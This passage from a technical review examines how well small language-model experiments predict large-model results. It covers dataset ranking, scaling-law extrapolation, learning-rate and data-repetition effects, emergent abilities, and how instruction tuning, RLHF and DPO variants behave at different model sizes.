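Magnusson and colleagues also tried the more elaborate method, which is to fit a scaling law to several small models for each dataset and rank the datasets by their predicted scores at full size. Their standard version has two steps. It predicts the loss from compute, then the accuracy from the loss:

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

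The second curve is S-shaped because accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high and levels off near its maximum once the loss is low. The team tried eight versions, which differed in the number of fitted constants, the checkpoints they included and whether they took one step or two. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small model size.

In principle, a scaling law should pick datasets better than a ranking at one size, because it can predict that one dataset will overtake another, while the ranking assumes that the order never changes. But extrapolation magnifies small errors, as it did when Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm with post-norm. Even the better scaling laws were off by about 3 percentage points per test, ten times the typical gap between neighbouring datasets in the ranking. This comparison slightly overstates the problem,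 because errors that affect all the datasets equally don't change the ranking, and errors on different tests partly cancel. Still, it suggests why fitting scaling laws didn't improve on ranking the datasets at one size.

This result weakens the usual justification for small experiments, because using scaling laws should have helped if the laws were what made the experiments work. The experiments worked about as well without them because most of the 25 datasets kept roughly the same order between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. That stable order is separate from the smoothness of each curve, and researchers have to check it for each kind of data and range of scale. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the measured trends cross, although they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

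Scaling laws may still be worth using to choose data when the gap in compute between the small models and the target is larger. The target here takes only about 50 times the compute of a 150-million-parameter model, which leaves little room for the curves to cross. The eight methods were also fairly simple, predicted test scores rather than loss, and used only one ratio of tokens to parameters.

### Very different datasets are easy to rank

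Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, measured how closely the losses of small and large models agree. They trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on each of ten datasets and compared their losses on six kinds of test text. The small models took 175 times less compute. The table gives the R² between the small and the large models' losses:

| Test text | R² |
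|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 |

Even smaller models, with 40 million parameters, remained reliable predictors on four of the six texts but were much less so on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The small models' accuracy mattered little. On HellaSwag, small models that answered no better than chance still had losses that closely tracked those of the large models.

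These correlations are impressive, but the datasets were very different, including scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and software documentation. The small models' losses on C4 varied by roughly one nat. With an R² of 0.99, the typical prediction error is a tenth of the standard deviation of the losses. If that standard deviation is 0.3 nats, the error is 0.03 nats, which at a loss of 3 is equivalent to changing compute by about 20 per cent under the 2020 law. A small model can therefore easily show that general web text beats scientific papers as training data for web text, but a developer choosing between two filters for the same web pages needs more precise predictions.

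### A learning rate can reverse the ranking

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* compares closer alternatives. Wang, Wu and colleagues built 23 datasets that differed in their mix of sources, filters and rules for removing duplicates. They mainly object that data teams train every small model with identical settings to make the test fair, while the engineers who train the large model tune the settings for the dataset they receive. Data teams should therefore use the small models to look for the dataset that will be best after tuning.

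In one comparison, the team trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. DCLM gave lower loss and better benchmark scores at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher learning rate that was also a reasonable choice.

A single training step shows how this can happen. Let $g$ be the gradient on the training data, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on the test text. The step moves the parameters by $-\eta g$, and a Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in the test loss:

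$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot g \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

The first term measures how well the step aligns with the direction that would improve the test loss. The second contains $H$, the curvature of the test loss, and is the penalty for stepping so far that the slope changes along the way. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter, so at very low learning rates only the first matters.

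In an invented example, dataset A has a first-term coefficient $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot g$ of 1.0 and a curvature $g^{\top}Hg$ of 4, while dataset B has 0.9 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.05, A lowers the loss by 0.045 and B by 0.0425. With a learning rate of 0.2, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14. The order reverses at a learning rate of 0.1.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They compared how small models ranked datasets with how larger models, tuned separately for each dataset, ranked them. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. At a rate of about 10⁻⁵ or lower, the correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter one rose above 0.95.

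These figures can be compared with those from *DataDecide* because decision accuracy is a rescaled form of another rank correlation, Kendall's tau, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) explains. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78 per cent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.95 means about 90 per cent. The two studies' results for standard practice are therefore close, and the low learning rate would more than halve the errors.

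The remedy is a little odd, because a model trained at such a low learning rate learns very little. Going by the first term of the expansion, its loss mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. Wang and colleagues found that ranking datasets by this loss gave the same order as ranking them after full tuning, and they proved a similar result for a much simpler kind of model. But a dataset that helps only late in training, after the model has learned the basics, might do badly in such a test. The largest targets had only 1 billion parameters, and tuning them for every dataset was a large part of a project that took more than 20,000 training runs. Nobody has shown that the method works for targets a hundred times larger, or tried it with repeated text, which is common in large runs.

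### When good text runs out

Suppose a strict filter keeps 200 billion tokens of very good text. A team tests the filter by training a small model on 20 billion of those tokens, so the model sees a tenth of the text, once. The full run trains a large model on 2 trillion tokens, so that model reads all of the text ten times. Its result depends partly on how much a model gains from rereading the same text, which the small test didn't measure. A looser filter that keeps a trillion tokens might do worse in the small test, because its text is worse on average, but better in the full run, where the model would read everything only twice.

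Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over a dataset are as good as new text, and that further passes help less and less, as Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) recount in *Repetition Mismatch*. Ordinary scaling laws ignore this. *InfoLaw* (2026) finds that they fit well when no text repeats but are of limited use once developers repeat text and favour the better parts of it. A longer run repeats a finite dataset more times, which in effect makes it a different dataset.

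A developer can correct the test by shrinking the data along with the run. If a dataset of $n$ tokens supplies a share $h$ of a run of $T$ tokens, the model goes through it

$$\text{passes} = \frac{hT}{n}$$

times. Dividing both $T$ and $n$ by the same number leaves the passes unchanged. In the example, the test is 100 times shorter than the full run, so the team should keep only 2 billion tokens of the filtered text and let the small model read them ten times. Reflection AI did something similar for Beam.

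Zhou and colleagues tested the correction on mixtures of ordinary web text and WikiText, a collection of about 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles. They wanted to find the best share of web text for a long run of a 1.17-billion-parameter model. Their estimate from a run with a sixteenth of the tokens was off by 85 percentage points when the run drew on all of WikiText, and by 10 points when they also cut WikiText to a sixteenth of its size. They could get equally close without the correction by extending a trend from two shorter runs, but those runs used 19 per cent of the long run's tokens instead of 6.

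These tests shortened the run but kept the model at full size. Shrinking the model can also mislead, because larger models tend to memorize repeated text sooner. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million parameters reached a lower loss with 36 passes over Wikipedia-derived text than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes were better by 0.139 nats, a large difference for a model little more than twice the size. Choosing the number of passes with a small model can therefore result in too many for a larger one, even when the test repeats the data exactly as often as the full run would.

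*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit repeated data faster than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. As repetition increases, the mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage over dense ones. A developer who tests data on a small dense model but plans to train a large mixture-of-experts model, as many now do, is likely to underestimate the harm from repetition.

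### Filters that help small models more

Repetition is one reason the best filter can depend on scale. Mohri and colleagues credit Goyal and colleagues with arguing in 2024 that developers should choose a filter's strictness based on their compute. Goyal's team studied models that connect images with text and concluded that less aggressive filters are best when compute is plentiful. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* finds the same pattern in language models, even before any text repeats, so larger models seem to get more out of mediocre text.

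Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case by comparing filters with no filter. They drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, ranging from a simple rule that kept half of the text to the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, which kept 2.1 per cent. They trained models of several sizes on each of the six datasets for increasing lengths of time and measured their loss on three other collections of text. The unfiltered pool gave the worst results of the six with little compute, but the best with the most compute.

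The unfiltered pool overtook all five filtered sets for models with 330 million parameters or more, but it seemed unlikely to overtake four of them at 15 million parameters, however long the model was trained. Training the small model for longer would therefore not have revealed the change in ranking.

The researchers even added documents with the words in random order. These hurt the smallest model, but models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most amounts of the scrambled text than without it. Their explanation is that a large model can keep good and bad text apart and still learn something from the bad, such as which words tend to occur in the same document, while a small model lacks the capacity to do this.

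Filters are still useful for now, though. In the experiment, the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so those models repeated their text many times. Real pools are much larger. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would beat one of the standard filtered versions only at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. This estimate is very uncertain because it extends trends from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger. An intermediate filter is probably the best choice today. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* finds that unfiltered text without repetition beats strictly filtered text with repetition, but that an intermediate filter with some repetition would probably beat both.

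### A good ranking with a bad winner

Decision accuracy weights all pairs equally, but a team uses only the top of the ranking. The measure that matters to the team is regret, which is the best dataset's score minus the score of the one it chose. Viola shows how much the two measures can differ. Moving the worst of the 25 datasets in *DataDecide* to the top of the true ranking misorders only the 24 pairs that include it, so 276 of the 300 pairs are still right and decision accuracy is 92 per cent. A team that followed this ranking would train on the worst dataset, and its regret would be the full 7.6 points between the best and the worst.

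None of the small models in *DataDecide* reached 92 per cent decision accuracy, so that measure alone could not rule out the worst choice, though the actual losses were smaller. Viola found that the top-ranked dataset was within one point of the best for 4 of the 13 smaller sizes and further off for the other nine. A ranking can also contain many errors and still lead to a choice nearly as good as the best, if it confuses only datasets that are nearly tied.

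A high correlation between the scores of small and large models also doesn't show that the small models pick the right data. Across all datasets and tests, the 530-million-parameter models' scores had a correlation of 0.977 with the target models' scores. Viola calculates that even with a correlation this high, a team choosing a separate dataset for each test could make the worst possible choices. Some tests are easier than others for every model, which raises the correlation but isn't evidence about which dataset is better.

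The small models' training settings affect regret as well as rank. Wang and colleagues used small models to shortlist a few datasets, then chose the best of those at full size. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, the regret, or gap in loss between the chosen dataset and the best one available, could still exceed 0.25 nats. At a loss of 3, that is equivalent to about a fivefold difference in compute under the 2020 law. Very low learning rates consistently gave the smallest regret.

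Picking several finalists is still a sensible precaution, because the best dataset then only has to rank near the top in the first test. With the model sizes in *DataDecide*, a team could test all 25 datasets at 60 million parameters and the best three again at 300 million, using a little under a third of the compute of one target run. If the full run would repeat any finalist's data, the team should shrink the datasets in both rounds so that the small runs repeat data too. Otherwise the second test will have the same bias as the first.

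## Does a lower loss in small models predict better task performance in large ones?

Developers want a large model that writes working code and answers questions correctly, and they use loss as a stand-in for these abilities. Most of the evidence on optimizers and architectures is about loss, so a developer who relies on it must also predict task scores from loss. Those predictions have been less reliable than predictions of loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) calls scaling laws for task performance "substantially noisier and less reliable".

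### From compute to loss to task score

Gadre and colleagues used the same two steps as Magnusson and colleagues' forecasts for datasets, from compute to loss and then from loss to score. Their law for the loss also takes account of the number of tokens per parameter, and their second curve gives the average error rate on a set of tests from the loss $L$:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

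At a high loss, the last term is close to zero and the error rate stays near its ceiling $\epsilon$. As the loss falls, the term grows, and each further reduction of the same size lowers the error rate by more than the one before.

One study used 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters to test whether loss in small models predicts task performance in large ones. From runs that together took one-twentieth of the compute used to train the largest model, it predicted that model's average error rate on 17 tests to within 0.05 per cent. With two other training datasets, the same method was off by 0.14 and 2.94 per cent, so the best result was probably partly luck.

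Gadre and colleagues needed larger models to predict error rate from loss than to predict loss from compute. Models of up to 411 million parameters were enough to fit the law for loss. But when they left the one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit for error rate, the prediction was off by 10.64 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent. Predictions were also much less accurate for single tests than for the average across tests. On HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by between 26 and 82 per cent, depending on the training data.

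One reason for the weakness is that pretraining loss averages over every token of ordinary text, and few of those tokens involve a task such as adding two numbers. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a task score depends on the probability a model assigns to the right answer to a particular question. That probability can improve faster or more slowly than the average loss. Scoring the answer as right or wrong then discards more information. Any error in the predicted loss also carries over into the predicted score.

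Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $Q$ is accuracy corrected for lucky guesses. In an invented example where $\alpha$ is 0.2, a model that gets 10 per cent right would reach 23 per cent with ten times the compute, then 40, 56 and 69 per cent with each further tenfold increase. The gains grow at first and then shrink, as they do on many real tests.

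The direct law was off by about 2 per cent on average for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 6 to 7 per cent. Krajewski and colleagues had to leave out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because small models' scores were too erratic to fit. Their law also describes only one recipe at a time. An error of 2 per cent on an accuracy of 70 per cent is 1.4 points, which is several times the typical gap between neighbours in Magnusson and colleagues' ranking of 25 datasets.

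### How many tasks follow the trend?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined Gadre and colleagues' models on each of 46 tests separately. On 18 of them (39 per cent), the score improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

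The two papers draw on the same models, so they contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 tests on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points, and their accurate predictions were for the average score across those tests. An average can change smoothly even when the scores on individual tests do not. Lourie and colleagues found that the score on CommonsenseQA, one of the 17, did not move steadily in one direction.

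The 39 per cent figure also depends on which models were tested. Most of the models had at most 411 million parameters, which is too small for many of the harder tests, so larger models might well show more regular trends.

The relationship between loss and task performance can depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss, which makes training recipes harder to compare. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. When they measured the loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, but when they measured it on programming languages, the C4 models seemed to score much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, changing the text reversed which training set looked better.

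The scores had not changed. A model trained on little code has a high loss on code, so its points on the plot shift towards higher loss, and it seems to do surprisingly well for a model with such a high loss.

Small differences in the test and the range of losses studied can also affect whether a trend appears. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that both Gadre's and Magnusson's teams had used. CommonsenseQA showed a clean trend in Magnusson's version but not in Gadre's, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in Magnusson's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

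### Do some abilities appear suddenly?

The steep rises are the most disputed of these patterns. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. In one of their dozens of examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

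Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without any such change. Someone judging from the smaller models alone could have wrongly concluded that the change was necessary.

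Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. According to Wei and colleagues, it beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more, so a team that had tried it only on small models would have dropped it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

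| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per answer token (nats) | Share of whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

The model in the first row would most likely score zero on a test with 200 questions. Most of the fall in loss has happened by the second row, but the score there is only 11 per cent. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

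Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real tokens aren't independent, but GPT-3 models behaved much as the formula predicts. As the models got larger, their accuracy on arithmetic jumped, while the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. Testing with many more questions showed that even the smallest model beat chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the abilities that other researchers had marked as emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model's top choice was correct.

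A small model that scores zero on a task may still be improving in ways a smoother score can measure, which makes small experiments more useful. But smoother scores have not removed all the irregularity in task performance.

One difficulty is converting a smooth score back into the one people care about. In the example, predicting $p$ as 0.92 when it is really 0.90 gives a predicted score of 43 per cent instead of 35. Partial credit can also reward useless answers. If a sum comes to 6,912, the answer 9,912 has three of its four digits right. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, the number of wrong tokens was only weakly related to the share of exact matches.

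Some thresholds remain when the scoring rule changes. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text. On two sets of exam questions and two sets of maths problems, the models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then improved steadily. For the exam questions, the probability the models gave to the correct choice showed the same threshold. The Brier score, another smooth measure, had already been improving before that point, though Du and colleagues argue that this need not reflect progress on the task. The value of 2.2 depends on their text and tokenizer, so other developers can't simply adopt it.

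A few tasks may need a minimum model size for structural reasons. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. A developer could not predict success on that problem from models with too few layers, whatever scoring rule they used.

Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about most of the published jumps, because so many of them depended on two scoring rules. But if both of a team's recipes leave its small models at chance, the team still can't tell from the test score which recipe is better, whatever the cause.

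### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task falls as models grow. For example, larger models can do worse when asked to change the last word of a famous quotation, because they remember the original better. In U-shaped scaling, performance first falls and then recovers as models grow. A developer who tested only models on the falling side would wrongly predict that performance would keep falling.

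Something similar can happen during training. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on the same text on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems. The larger models improved steadily, but the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model was noisy and drifted downwards.

Opposite trends can also cancel out. If a model gets better at the easy half of a test while getting worse at the hard half, its overall score may stay flat until it starts improving on the hard half, and the rise then looks sudden. A smoother scoring rule would not fix this, because the average would still mix the two halves.

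### Changes to the model and changes to the data

A developer who only wants to compare two recipes may not need to predict a score. If the same curve relates loss to score with and without a change, then a change that lowers the large model's loss moves the model along that curve, and it will score as well as an ordinary model with the same loss. This holds even if the curve has a threshold, since the model with the lower loss reaches it first. On a task with inverse scaling, where scores get worse as loss falls, the model with the lower loss would also start to do worse first.

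Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which changes leave the curve where it was. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The points followed power laws:

$$L_{\text{test}} = K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where the two $E$ terms are irreducible losses and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Changing the training data shifted the curve a lot. Changing the model's size, its context length, the learning rate, the schedule or the weight decay hardly moved it, and changing the tokenizer usually made only a small difference. Even replacing a Transformer with Mamba, an architecture that carries a running memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens, had little effect.

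The following losses, in nats, come from models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens:

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama (Transformer) | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama (Transformer) | 3.41 | 4.68 |
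| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama (Transformer) | 3.58 | 4.78 |

A team choosing a dataset by the loss on general text would pick the Pile, but the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, web text selected for its educational value, do far better on the test answers. More than half of their lead comes from MMLU, and educational text presumably resembles its exam questions. The C4 and FineWeb-Edu models have almost the same loss on general text, but their losses on the test answers differ by more than 0.7 nats.

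A lower loss in small models is better evidence for a new optimizer or architecture than for a new dataset. When the data stays the same, the developer mainly has to show that the gain in loss carries over to the large model. A new dataset can also change the task scores that go with a given loss, so the developer has to measure that change too. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters trained on the same text had nearly the same task scores whenever they had the same loss.

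The rule is only approximate. In the table, the Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a slightly lower loss on general text than the Mamba model, but its loss on the test answers is 0.16 nats higher. A pair of slightly smaller models shows the same reversal. Two curves can look identical on a plot that spans several nats and still differ too much for the rule to decide between close alternatives. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also cites a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks.

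The evidence on optimizers is thin as well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues meant to compare Adam with AdamW, but most of their Adam runs failed to converge, and they did not try anything like Muon. They mention a 2024 study by Saunshi and colleagues in which gradually building up a model from a shallower one changed how loss translated into accuracy. They also used the loss on correct answers in place of accuracy, so the second half of the problem, predicting accuracy from that loss, remains.

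### Getting more information out of small models

Several teams have tried to make small models' results more informative by changing the test. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues measured two properties of each benchmark. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies over the last few checkpoints of its run, relative to its average. Neither predicted decision accuracy well by itself, but the ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation in that accuracy between benchmarks.

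A developer can therefore choose benchmarks by this ratio, or improve a benchmark's ratio. Keeping only the 16 best of MMLU's 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, although it left far fewer questions. Averaging each model's scores over its final checkpoints raised decision accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for the average of 30 benchmarks.

The largest gains came from replacing the usual score with the loss on the correct answer, measured per byte of text. The table gives decision accuracy when models with 150 million parameters rank datasets for models with 1 billion:

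| Benchmark | Usual score | Loss on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 46% | 77% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74% | 96% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% |
| SQuAD | 60% | 62% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 77% | 84% |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the team calculates decision accuracy using the same score for the small and large models. The right-hand column therefore shows that small models can predict which large model will have the lower loss on the answers. Magnusson and colleagues judged the large models by their actual accuracy and found no such benefit on mathematics.

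Koh and colleagues took the idea further with a method they call rBridge. A benchmark's official answer is often a bare number or letter, which looks nothing like the text a small model has trained on. They asked a leading model to write out its reasoning for each question and measured the small model's loss on that reasoning. Each token counts in proportion to the leading model's confidence in it, so that a step in the argument should matter more than a line break:

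$$\text{weighted loss of token } i = -\ln p_{\text{small}}(x_i) \times w_i$$

This measure, applied to models with fewer than 100 million parameters, ranked 25 datasets for a 1.2-billion-parameter target model with a decision accuracy of up to 80.8 per cent. To reach the same accuracy, the best alternative needed at least 100 times as much compute. The comparison used only two fairly easy tests because harder reasoning tests were too noisy even at the target model's size.

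In a second experiment, Koh and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the scores of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models on harder tests. The predictions were off by an average of about 1.3 to 1.5 points across six tests. The training data stayed the same and only the length of training varied, so the result concerns progress within one recipe. They also applied the fitted curves to one new dataset, with 7-billion-parameter models as the targets. The results were good, which is encouraging because the data usually matters a lot.

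Recent work deals more directly with scores near zero and with irregular curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network trained on public checkpoints to predict a model's accuracy from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming a particular formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve.

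van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the tests easier by a controlled amount. They showed the model the beginning of a worked solution, or a solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. More help raised accuracy smoothly, in much the same way as more compute did. Leaving out the terms for a minimum and a maximum score, their law is

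$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}$$

where $H$ is the amount of help. Small models with hints reach the part of the curve that large models reach without them. The researchers can therefore fit the law to small models at every level of help, then set $H$ to zero and read off the large model's score.

A scaling law that used hints, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, predicted the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of its actual 25.9 per cent. An ordinary law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations barely improved it. The best result required a stronger model that could see the solutions. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

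An error of 4 points is still too large for separate forecasts of two similar recipes to show which is better. Hints may be more useful for comparing models of the same size, because they widen the gaps between models while mostly preserving their order. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that ranking nearly equal models from one attempt per problem with a hint was as accurate as ranking them from five attempts without one.

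## Do the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning carry over from small models?

The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues cover pretraining, not reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The laws have no term for the model that training starts from, and they don't predict task scores, human preferences or the rate of harmful answers, which are the main measures developers use to judge these later stages. Any grounds for trusting a fine-tuning test on a small model must therefore come from experiments on fine-tuning.

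Gains made in pretraining seem to survive the later stages of training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), small models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the relation became more consistent as the researchers used more compute for reinforcement learning. Past results are less reassuring for changes to the later stages themselves.

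### Methods that hurt small models and helped large ones

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning a model on many tasks written as instructions, such as "Translate this sentence into French". Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used it to make a Google model called FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups of similar tasks and kept whole groups out of training, so that they could test the model on kinds of tasks it had not been trained on.

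"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" reports the effect of instruction tuning on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Each model was tuned on seven groups of tasks and tested on three others. Instruction tuning clearly raised the average score of the two largest models but lowered the scores of the other three, so a developer who had tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters would have rejected it.

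The FLAN team suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks uses up a small model's whole capacity and makes it worse at other tasks. They thought a large model has capacity left over after learning the same tasks, and also learns to follow instructions in general. They did not test this explanation.

The effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback also differed between small and large models. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models before and after this training on seven tests of knowledge and language. Without worked examples in the prompt, small models did worse after training,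 a loss known as the alignment tax, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. With worked examples, the large models did about as well as before.

Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models". Their explanation draws on earlier findings that larger models learn more effectively from fine-tuning and forget less of what they already know. This differs slightly from the capacity explanation, because a model with room for the new tasks could still overwrite old skills while learning them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already found that the benefits of milder interventions increased with model size.

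More recent results suggest that the harm does not set in at a fixed size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths with several methods, and none moved its average on three general benchmarks by more than 0.29 points. By contrast, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to avoid false answers and risky stated preferences, and only one of six runs reached the target without losing more than 2 points on MMLU.

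The tests and the amount of training differ too much from those of 2021 and 2022 for a direct comparison, and Li's models had already been instruction-tuned. The effect also depends on the training method as well as model size. Canale notes that OpenAI greatly reduced the alignment tax in its InstructGPT models by mixing some pretraining into the reinforcement learning. An effect's change of sign between two model sizes may therefore disappear when the developer improves the method.

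### Which method wins, and with which settings?

Developers also use small models to choose between methods of fine-tuning. A common one is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate model of people's preferences. For a prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

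Here $\pi$ is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the starting model gave to it, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more than the starting model did. The hyperparameter $\beta$ sets the balance between fitting the pairs and staying close to the starting model. The SimPO variant leaves out the starting model and divides each log-probability by the length of the answer.

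Li compared these methods with supervised fine-tuning, which simply trains on correct solutions, and scored the models on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of answers marked correct:

| Parameters | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
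| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranked last of the three methods at every model size except the largest, 7 billion parameters, where it ranked first. Li attributes the reversal to scale. The 7-billion-parameter runs trained only a small set of added weights, unlike the main runs at smaller sizes, but training this way made little difference at 3 billion parameters.

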